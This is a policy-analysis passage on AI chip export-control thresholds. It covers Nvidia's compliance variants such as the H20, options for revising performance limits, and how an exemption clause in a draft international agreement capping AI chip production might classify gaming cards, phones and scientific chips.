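APP is still in use. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the APP limit after the December 2009 Wassenaar meeting, and Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* records another increase after the December 2015 meeting. AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its server processors.

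### How fast designers and regulators moved after 2022

With MTOPS, ordinary progress carried civilian products up to a fixed limit. Since 2022, chip companies have also moved in the other direction, bringing faster chips down to just below it. The table counts from each rule or notice to the maker's announcement or first orders, and from there to the US restriction:

| Compliance variant | Rule or notice | Months until the variant appeared | Months until the US restricted it |
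|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 | 1 | 11 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 | 5 | 7 |
| Intel Gaudi 2, China version | October 2022 | 9 | 3 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090D | October 2023 | 2 | Not restricted |
| Nvidia H20 | October 2023 | About 4 | 14 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090D | October 2023 | 15 | 3, if the April 2025 limits cover gaming cards |
| Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 and RTX Pro 6000D | April 2025 | 4 | Not restricted |

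The A800's one-month turnaround slightly understates the time Nvidia had, because the government had warned it by letter in August 2022. Even so, Nvidia usually needed less than half a year to produce a variant, because most variants are existing designs with links, processor blocks, memory chips or other parts switched off or left out. A new die would have taken years. A regulator could therefore gain time by choosing a criterion that makers can't meet by disabling part of a finished chip.

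At a defence conference in December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular "cut line" in a way that still let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20's specifications had leaked the month before, but the US did not require a licence for it until 16 months after the speech, under the next administration.

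The delay let a lot of hardware through. The Institute for Progress estimated in April 2025 that China already had roughly 1 million H20s. Together, they have the TPP of about 150,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 1.2 million.

### The case that hardware thresholds are futile

Gupta and colleagues conclude from this cycle that hardware limits don't work. In their view, Chinese companies can do leading work on the chips the rules allow, better software makes those chips more useful every year, and restricted chips reach China anyway. They expect chipmakers to keep designing for the limits because the market is valuable. They put China's video game hardware market alone at about $33 billion in 2023.

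Their main example is Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, the language model whose published code names the H20. They also tried to identify the hardware from the code alone:

- The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips.
- It uses the BF16 number format, which Nvidia's chips have supported only since the generation of the A100.
- It lets chips in different servers read each other's memory directly, a feature that Nvidia reserves for its data-centre chips.

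This narrows the search to a few recent accelerators, but it can't distinguish an H20 from an H100. Identifying the chip as an H20 therefore depends on Tencent's own statement, and a company that had smuggled H100s would have reason to name a legal chip instead.

Gupta and colleagues support the software argument by citing mixtures of experts, software that spreads a model over many chips, and methods such as mixed-precision training, which can be up to 2.5 times as fast on an A100 as training entirely in 32 bits. As evidence of access to restricted hardware, they cite Tencent researchers who reported using A100s and H100s, and a Financial Times report that two sanctioned Chinese companies rented A100s through a cloud service.

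They would rather have the government identify harmful uses of AI and build tests for them. Officials would then train models on restricted hardware to find out what a Chinese laboratory could achieve with it. They would learn more from this than from a TPP figure. But exporters could not use the results to determine which chips need a licence, so the government would still need some hardware limit as long as it wants to control chips.

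### What the variants cost their buyers

The Institute for Progress replies that the variants are still weaker than the chips Nvidia sells in the US, and that Chinese companies would probably have advanced much faster with full access. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He has no obvious reason to flatter US policy, so this is good evidence, although a company short of chips has an interest in complaining about the bans.

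The prices support the Institute for training but not for text generation. It reports Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s worth $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. At $30,000 for an H100, the comparison is:

| Chip | Price per unit of TPP | Price per GB per second of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.90 | $9.00 |
| H20 | $5.20 | $3.10 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | At least $2.90 if its TPP is below 2,400 | $5.00 |

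An H20 buyer paid almost three times as much per unit of arithmetic performance as an H100 buyer, but only about a third as much per unit of memory bandwidth. After the April 2025 limits, each unit of bandwidth cost about 60 percent more on the RTX Pro 6000D than on the H20. So a threshold can raise a buyer's costs, but only for the resource it limits.

### The test of Chinese models

By late 2026, the best Chinese models were only months behind the best US ones, so the controls had probably not stopped Chinese laboratories from doing leading work. The controls may still have had an effect, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them.

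The comparison is also a poor test of the thresholds, because Chinese laboratories did not depend only on chips below them. Some laboratories smuggled in accelerators or rented them abroad. Huawei built accelerators from dies made by TSMC, and several large internet companies received licensed H200s in 2026. A laboratory's success with smuggled H100s shows that enforcement is weak, but it does not show whether 4,800 was the right number. If exempt chips had been good enough, laboratories would have had less reason to smuggle.

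DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence because DeepSeek described both its hardware and its methods. Training it took 2.79 million H800-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 31 million H100-hours. DeepSeek reported better results than Llama on most tests. Almost all of the reduction in chip-hours came from needing fewer operations, roughly 3 × 10²⁴ instead of 4 × 10²⁵. The H800's slower links were a small handicap compared with that reduction.

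DeepSeek published its methods, however, so a US laboratory with H100s can use them too. Better chips remain an advantage when both sides have the same software, which matters if a government wants to keep a lead over a rival, but if it wants to keep anyone from reaching a certain level of AI, each improvement in software weakens the limit. The argument from software is therefore stronger against a worldwide cap on chip production than against the export controls it was written about.

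### Ways to revise a threshold

The TPP limit has been 4,800 since BIS introduced TPP in 2023, and the earlier measure used the same number in 2022. That was 30 percent of the TPP of the H100, then Nvidia's best accelerator, and is 8 percent of Blackwell Ultra's. A fixed number is easy to check and lets companies plan, but as chips improve, it becomes stricter relative to new accelerators and covers more civilian products, eventually including laptops.

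A limit can also move with the market. In 2000, experts suggested to GAO that licences could apply to computers powerful enough for the published list of the world's 500 fastest. Sandia National Laboratory proposed basing the limit on ordinary processors instead. Every six months, officials would determine which processors had entered mass production and set the limit at some multiple of their performance. The table applies these ideas to current chips:

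| Method | TPP limit in late 2022 | TPP limit with current chips | H200 exempt? | RTX 5090 exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 4,800 | 4,800 | No | No |
| 30 percent of the best accelerator, taken as Blackwell Ultra today | 4,750 | 18,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2 times the fastest gaming card | 6,300 | 8,000 | No | Yes |

A limit set as a share of the best chip's performance keeps the relative gap constant, but lets a rival's absolute capacity grow with each generation. It also lets the leading chipmaker raise the limit on its own chips by releasing a faster one. Without Blackwell Ultra's extra 4-bit speed, for example, the limit would be 12,000 instead of 18,000, and the H200 would still be restricted. If several companies make comparable chips, a regulator could reduce the leading maker's influence by averaging the best chip from each.

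Tying the limit to gaming cards protects civilian products more directly. But a limit of 8,000 would also exempt the L40S data-centre card unless the regulator kept the intended-market test, and Nvidia could raise the limit by making its gaming cards faster at AI. One US official told GAO that an index based on sales was flawed because it wasn't based on national security.

Commerce's technical advisers also considered counting processors instead of measuring their speed, so that the limit would not need to change as processors improved. They could not find an agreed definition of a processor.

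Under a scheduled review, officials set a new threshold at regular intervals. In 1997, a group of government, industry and academic experts recommended that the government re-evaluate any export control measure every two years. That is slow for AI, because the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.43 years. At that rate, it would grow about 2.6-fold between reviews. If a compliance variant appeared one to five months after a review, as the A800 and H800 did after the 2022 rule, its maker could sell it for at least 19 months before the next review.

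Buyers can also use the delay before a new rule to stockpile. According to the Institute for Progress, plans to control high-bandwidth memory leaked almost six months before the December 2024 rule, and Huawei stockpiled a year's worth. The Institute wants a government team of engineers to forecast which features will matter. Such forecasts might have led BIS to limit memory bandwidth before the H20 went on sale.

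Official discretion is faster. The H20 notice took effect at once, and a maker can't design precisely to a limit that officials might move the next day. But officials can also easily reverse a decision they make by letter, as they did with the H20 three months later. Outsiders had no good way to judge whether the April 2025 limits made sense, because the government never published them.

### Tying exports to US sales

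In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, a condition that doesn't require a new performance figure. Applicants must also report how many units they have shipped to US customers, and the total TPP of the chips sent to China and Macau can't exceed half the total shipped to those customers.

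A variant made only for China has no US sales, so a limit of half of US sales would allow no exports. To fill the order for 1.3 million H20s under this condition, Nvidia would first have had to sell 2.6 million in the United States. Few US buyers would want that many chips with 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, although some might buy them to generate text. Nvidia could lower the price to raise US sales, but then it would lose money on two chips for every one it exported.

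The requirement that a chip already be on sale in January 2026 appears in the rule's summary but not in the regulation's list of certifications. If BIS applied only the listed certifications, a newer chip could qualify once it had enough US sales. A fixed cutoff date would also become outdated as the eligible chips got older.

Sandia proposed a similar test in 2000, in which a company would first sell perhaps 100 or 500 computers in the United States to show that the product was an ordinary commercial one. A chip company could easily sell that many today, but it would find the 50 percent limit much harder to satisfy with token sales.

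The condition doesn't apply to exempt chips, so Nvidia can still make gaming cards that it sells only in China. BIS could extend it by exempting a gaming card only if the maker sold the same version in its other main markets. Nvidia would then have to choose between giving all gamers the RTX 5090D's slower matrix arithmetic and leaving the Chinese market for top gaming cards. If it chose the slower arithmetic, gaming performance would hardly suffer, but US buyers who use their cards for AI would lose some speed.

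### Revising limits under a production cap

A production cap that slowed the development of accelerators would remove one reason to revise a fixed threshold, but it might not slow the development of phones, laptops and gaming cards. Makers might even move engineers and factory capacity to exempt products, which would then reach the threshold sooner.

A limit set at 30 percent of the best accelerator would become fixed if that accelerator stopped improving. The TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card grew about 11 percent a year between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, and at that rate it would take nine years to reach a limit fixed at 18,000. Under a limit of 1.2 times the fastest gaming card, exempt chips could keep improving and eventually catch up with the capped accelerators.

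Software would continue to improve in either case. One estimate is that the computation needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the same exempt chips could do the equivalent of nine times as much training after two years. Scheduled reviews would therefore have to be able to lower a limit, whereas every change in the MTOPS table is an increase. Lowering a limit is harder than raising one because people already own chips that would become restricted, and makers have designed products around the old limit.

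Governments would find it difficult to exercise discretion jointly. The United States proposed the 0.75 WT limit to the Wassenaar Arrangement in April 2005, the members agreed in December, and BIS put it into force in April 2006. Although the change loosened controls, it took a year, about three times as long as Nvidia needed to release new cards after the April 2025 notice.

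## An exemption clause for an agreement that caps chip production

The most detailed draft of an agreement that could cap chip production, by Scher and colleagues, has an unfinished definition of an AI chip. The draft would let an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow for replacing ageing chips and for modest growth, but the draft gives no number.

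### How the draft defines an AI chip

The draft covers chips "designed primarily for AI computations" and names GPUs, TPUs and NPUs as examples. It may also cover hardware designed for other purposes that can be effectively repurposed for AI. An annex, still unwritten, would define the scope more precisely.

The RTX 4090 shows why the annex matters. Nvidia designed the card mainly for games, which suggests that it isn't an AI chip. But it is a GPU, and Chinese workshops have repurposed it for AI servers, so the rest of the definition suggests that it is one. A phone chip is also hard to classify, because it isn't primarily for AI but contains an NPU.

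Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others. For chips already in use, they avoid the problem by measuring the total capacity of a cluster. That doesn't work for a production cap, because a chip leaving the factory doesn't belong to a cluster yet. They are more confident in their notes on production, where they expect inspectors to recognise current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their matrix units. Phones and gaming cards have matrix units too, so inspectors would have to rely mostly on HBM.

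A lot depends on the answer, because the draft does more with AI chips than count them:

- Inspectors would track every new AI chip until its owner installs it in a declared cluster. Read literally, this would end sales of new gaming cards to households if those cards are AI chips, although the draft lets people keep small numbers of AI chips outside declared sites.
- The draft restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips. A broad definition could therefore stop Qualcomm from improving a phone's NPU.
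- A broken AI chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from it without permission.

If a chip outside the definition was made on a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, members could still sell it to non-member countries only with authorisation and tracking. This rule would cover the main chip in almost any recent phone.

Other proposals don't fill the gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the US export criteria but warns that distributed training could undermine them. It also recommends early work on chips that can only run models or do other selected AI tasks. These chips could eventually qualify for their own exemption. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* leaves open whether consumer graphics cards need a special exemption.

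### What recent US bills define

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their September 2026 bill, defines superintelligence by what an AI system can do, such as matching human performance across a broad range of tasks. It lists export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad, but doesn't define the chips those controls would cover.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would need almost ten months to reach that total. A larger pool of gaming cards could also reach it, and the threshold would apply to both. A limit on training therefore needs no list of exempt chips, although enforcers still have to find the hardware.

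Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. These traits don't help classify a chip either, since the same accelerator can run systems with or without them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would make a new Department of Artificial Intelligence work with the State Department on international agreements. Those negotiations might produce a definition of covered chips.

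In March, Sanders had introduced a bill that does define hardware. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers all semiconductors and every product that contains an integrated circuit, with no performance threshold. It would prohibit exporting them to countries without comparable AI laws for use in an AI data centre, or for training or running AI models "at scale". Because the ban depends on intended use, it would not affect a phone shipped to a shop.

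The bill gives a physical definition of an AI data centre as an alternative to the "at scale" test, for which it sets no threshold. A site qualifies if its capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it either uses liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, draws about 30 megawatts and uses liquid cooling, so its site would count as an AI data centre whatever the machine computed.

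Sorting chips by end use suits an export control because each shipment has a destination. But a manufacturer that makes a million identical dies often doesn't know where they will end up.

### A combined test

The criteria from the earlier sections could form a single test. The version below is an illustration and not anyone's proposal:

- A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 1,600 is exempt.
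- A chip at or above 1,600 is exempt only if it has no HBM, its TPP is below 4,800 and its connections to other chips total less than 200 GB per second.
- A chip that fails one of these conditions can qualify as scientific if its ordinary FP64 units run at 10 percent or more of its dense 16-bit speed. The maker registers each one by serial number and location, and it stays outside the cap.
- Every other chip counts towards the cap according to its TPP.

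The link limit counts the same connections as the US rule of 2022. The table applies the test to products as sold:

| Chip | TPP | HBM | Links, GB per second | Result | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapdragon 8 Elite, phone | About 220 | No | Not needed | Exempt | Floor |
| Intel Panther Lake, laptop | 1,440 | No | Not needed | Exempt | Floor |
| PlayStation 5 Pro, console | About 2,400 | No | Under 200 | Exempt | Meets all conditions |
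| Nvidia Thor, cars and robots | 4,140 | No | Under 200 | Exempt | Meets all conditions |
| Nvidia RTX 5090D, gaming | 4,750 | No | 128 | Exempt | Meets all conditions |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, gaming | 5,285 | No | 64 | Counted | Ceiling |
| Nvidia L40, data centre | About 2,900 | No | 64 | Exempt | Meets all conditions |
| Intel Xeon 8592+, server processor | 1,992 to 3,041 | No | Over 600 | Counted | Links |
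| AMD MI430X, scientific | At least 36,800 | Yes | Probably over 200 | Registered | FP64 ratio |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Yes | 1,028 | Counted | HBM and links |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Yes | 1,028 | Counted | HBM, links and ceiling |
| Nvidia Rubin | Over 128,000 | Yes | About 3,600 | Counted | HBM, links and ceiling |

The test correctly covers the H20, which the 2023 US rule did not, and it exempts the phone, laptop, console and car computer. Four of the other results look wrong.

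The RTX 4090 counts towards the cap even though most buyers want it for games. A million of them would use as much of the allowance as about 330,000 H100s.

The L40 is exempt although Nvidia sells it for servers. Adding the US test of intended market would bring it under the cap, but whether the cap covered a chip would then depend on what its maker said about it before anyone had bought one.

The Xeon fails the link limit because it has 80 expansion lanes, which server owners use mostly for storage and network cards. Not counting expansion lanes would exempt it, but accelerator designers could then connect their chips through such lanes. Intel could instead switch off the Xeon's matrix units, which would put the chip below the floor.

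The MI430X is the most troubling case because it has more than twice the TPP of an H100, and registration shows where the chips are but doesn't limit how many a country can buy. A separate yearly quota for scientific chips would help. Scher and colleagues would also let inspectors restrict the numerical precision of chips in declared data centres, so a laboratory might have to use its MI430Xs only for 64-bit arithmetic. Each chip would then do 288 trillion operations per second, about 29 percent of an H100's 16-bit speed. Laboratories that combine simulation with AI would lose much of the performance they paid for.

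### Halving and doubling the ceiling

Changing the throughput ceiling moves mainly the gaming cards:

| Chip | Ceiling of 2,400 | Ceiling of 4,800 | Ceiling of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5 Pro | On the line | Exempt | Exempt |
| Nvidia L40 | Counted | Exempt | Exempt |
| Nvidia Thor | Counted | Exempt | Exempt |
| Nvidia RTX 5090D | Counted | Exempt | Exempt |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Counted | Counted | Exempt |
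| Nvidia L40S, data centre | Counted | Counted | Exempt |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Counted | Counted | Exempt |

The H20, H200 and Rubin count toward the cap in every column because of their HBM and links, so halving the ceiling gains little. It brings in the L40, but also a gaming card, a car computer and possibly a console.

Doubling the TPP limit would exempt the fastest gaming cards, but it would also exempt the L40S. It would make pooling easier too, since matching the TPP of 1,000 H100s would take about 1,650 exempt cards instead of 3,300. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how well inspectors can find large pools.

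The link limit will also become outdated. The next version of the expansion slot carries 256 GB per second in a full-width connection, so any gaming card above the floor that used it would exceed the limit.

### A gap below the floor

The floor of 1,600 makes it easy to design an accelerator that is exempt. Nvidia could cut the H20's arithmetic speed by another third, to a TPP of 1,599, and the chip would be exempt despite its HBM and fast links. Running the earlier example model, the modified chip could still generate up to 250 tokens per second for one user, as many as the H20.

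Lowering the floor for every chip wouldn't fix this, because the chip would still reach 250 tokens per second at a TPP of 799. A separate floor for chips with HBM, at a TPP of perhaps 100, would work better. A chip with the H20's memory could then generate about 390 tokens per second for all its users together, compared with about 9,000 for the H20.

Router chips with HBM would still be exempt. The processor in Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, has HBM and a TPP of about 216, so it would lose its automatic exemption. But its FP64 ratio is 25 percent, so its maker could register it as a scientific chip.

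### Judging the die and not its settings

A clause could rate a chip's die at the highest speed the silicon allows, regardless of the chip's settings. The H20 would then count as an H100, no matter how much of it Nvidia switched off. Nvidia would also be unable to register the H20 as a scientific chip by turning on its FP64 circuits, because the die's FP64 ratio at full speed is too low.

The same clause would also limit some gaming cards. The RTX 5090D shares a die with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with a TPP of about 8,000. With a ceiling of 4,800, neither the RTX 5090D nor any card made from the RTX 4090's die would be exempt. An agreement that applied its ceiling to dies would need to set it above 8,000 to exempt the top gaming cards, and that would also exempt the L40 and L40S.

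If negotiators kept the lower ceiling, Nvidia would have to design a separate gaming die, which would cost perhaps $50 per card if it sold a million cards. Intel could no longer exempt the Xeon cheaply by switching off its matrix units, because they would still count. It would need a server die without them, which might not be worthwhile for a product that most customers buy to run databases.

States would have to let inspectors see the layouts of their companies' most valuable designs. The draft agreement's rules on training data are a model for this. Inspectors may examine the data on site, with their access logged, but may not take it away. Inspecting chips for weapons or codebreaking would be harder, because few governments would show those layouts to a rival. Scher and colleagues allow less intrusive checks at sensitive data centres, but the draft's article on chip production has no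 similar provision.

### One class for all variants of a die

A rule that put every product made from one die in the same class would require companies to disclose less. If any version counted towards the cap, all of them would. Companies would declare which die each product uses, and inspectors could check by opening a few samples. The parties would not have to agree on the theoretical speed of circuits that no buyer can use.

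However, a designer could release the exempt version first. If Nvidia sold a million gaming cards as exempt and put the same die into a counted data-centre card a year later, the gaming cards would already be in people's homes. The clause would therefore have to make the designer choose a class before production starts and forbid faster versions later. Under that rule, a small company that unexpectedly found AI customers for its graphics chip would need a new die to serve them.

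Designers could also change a layout slightly and call it a new die. To prevent that, the clause could treat two dies as one if they share most of their circuits, but checking this again requires access to the layouts. The clause would also need to define "most" carefully, because a laptop chip and an accelerator can use the same matrix unit design, and a loose definition would bring the laptop chip under the cap.

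Both clauses need a rule for packages with several dies. Otherwise, a maker could have each small die approved as exempt and then combine eight of them in one package. Counting the whole package as well as each die would prevent this.

### A review body

Scher and colleagues would create a Coalition Technical Body to propose changes to technical definitions. Each member of the Executive Council could veto the body's decisions. If delay would create a security risk, the body's director could immediately change some limits for 30 days. This power would cover the training thresholds, cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research, but not the definition of an AI chip.

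That omission would favour designers, who can release compliance variants within months. If the director could also provisionally count a suspicious chip, the maker would have to hold back part of its allowance while the body examined the design. But after 30 days, the United States could veto a decision against an Nvidia chip, and China could veto one against a Huawei chip.

An agreement could reverse the default, so that a new design above the floor counts toward the cap until the body exempts it. A veto would then preserve the cap, but either country could use it to block the other's civilian products. For example, China could hold up an American gaming card to win a concession in an unrelated trade dispute. Applying the numerical test automatically and sending only disputed designs to the body would give both countries fewer chances to do this.

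A review would not affect makers of phones and most laptops as long as their chips stayed below the floor. Sony might lose a month or two on a console that takes years to develop. Gaming cards have shorter product cycles, so a delay would hurt their makers more. Companies would also have to reveal specifications before launch to a body in which their competitors' governments take part, and a leak could do them more damage than the delay.
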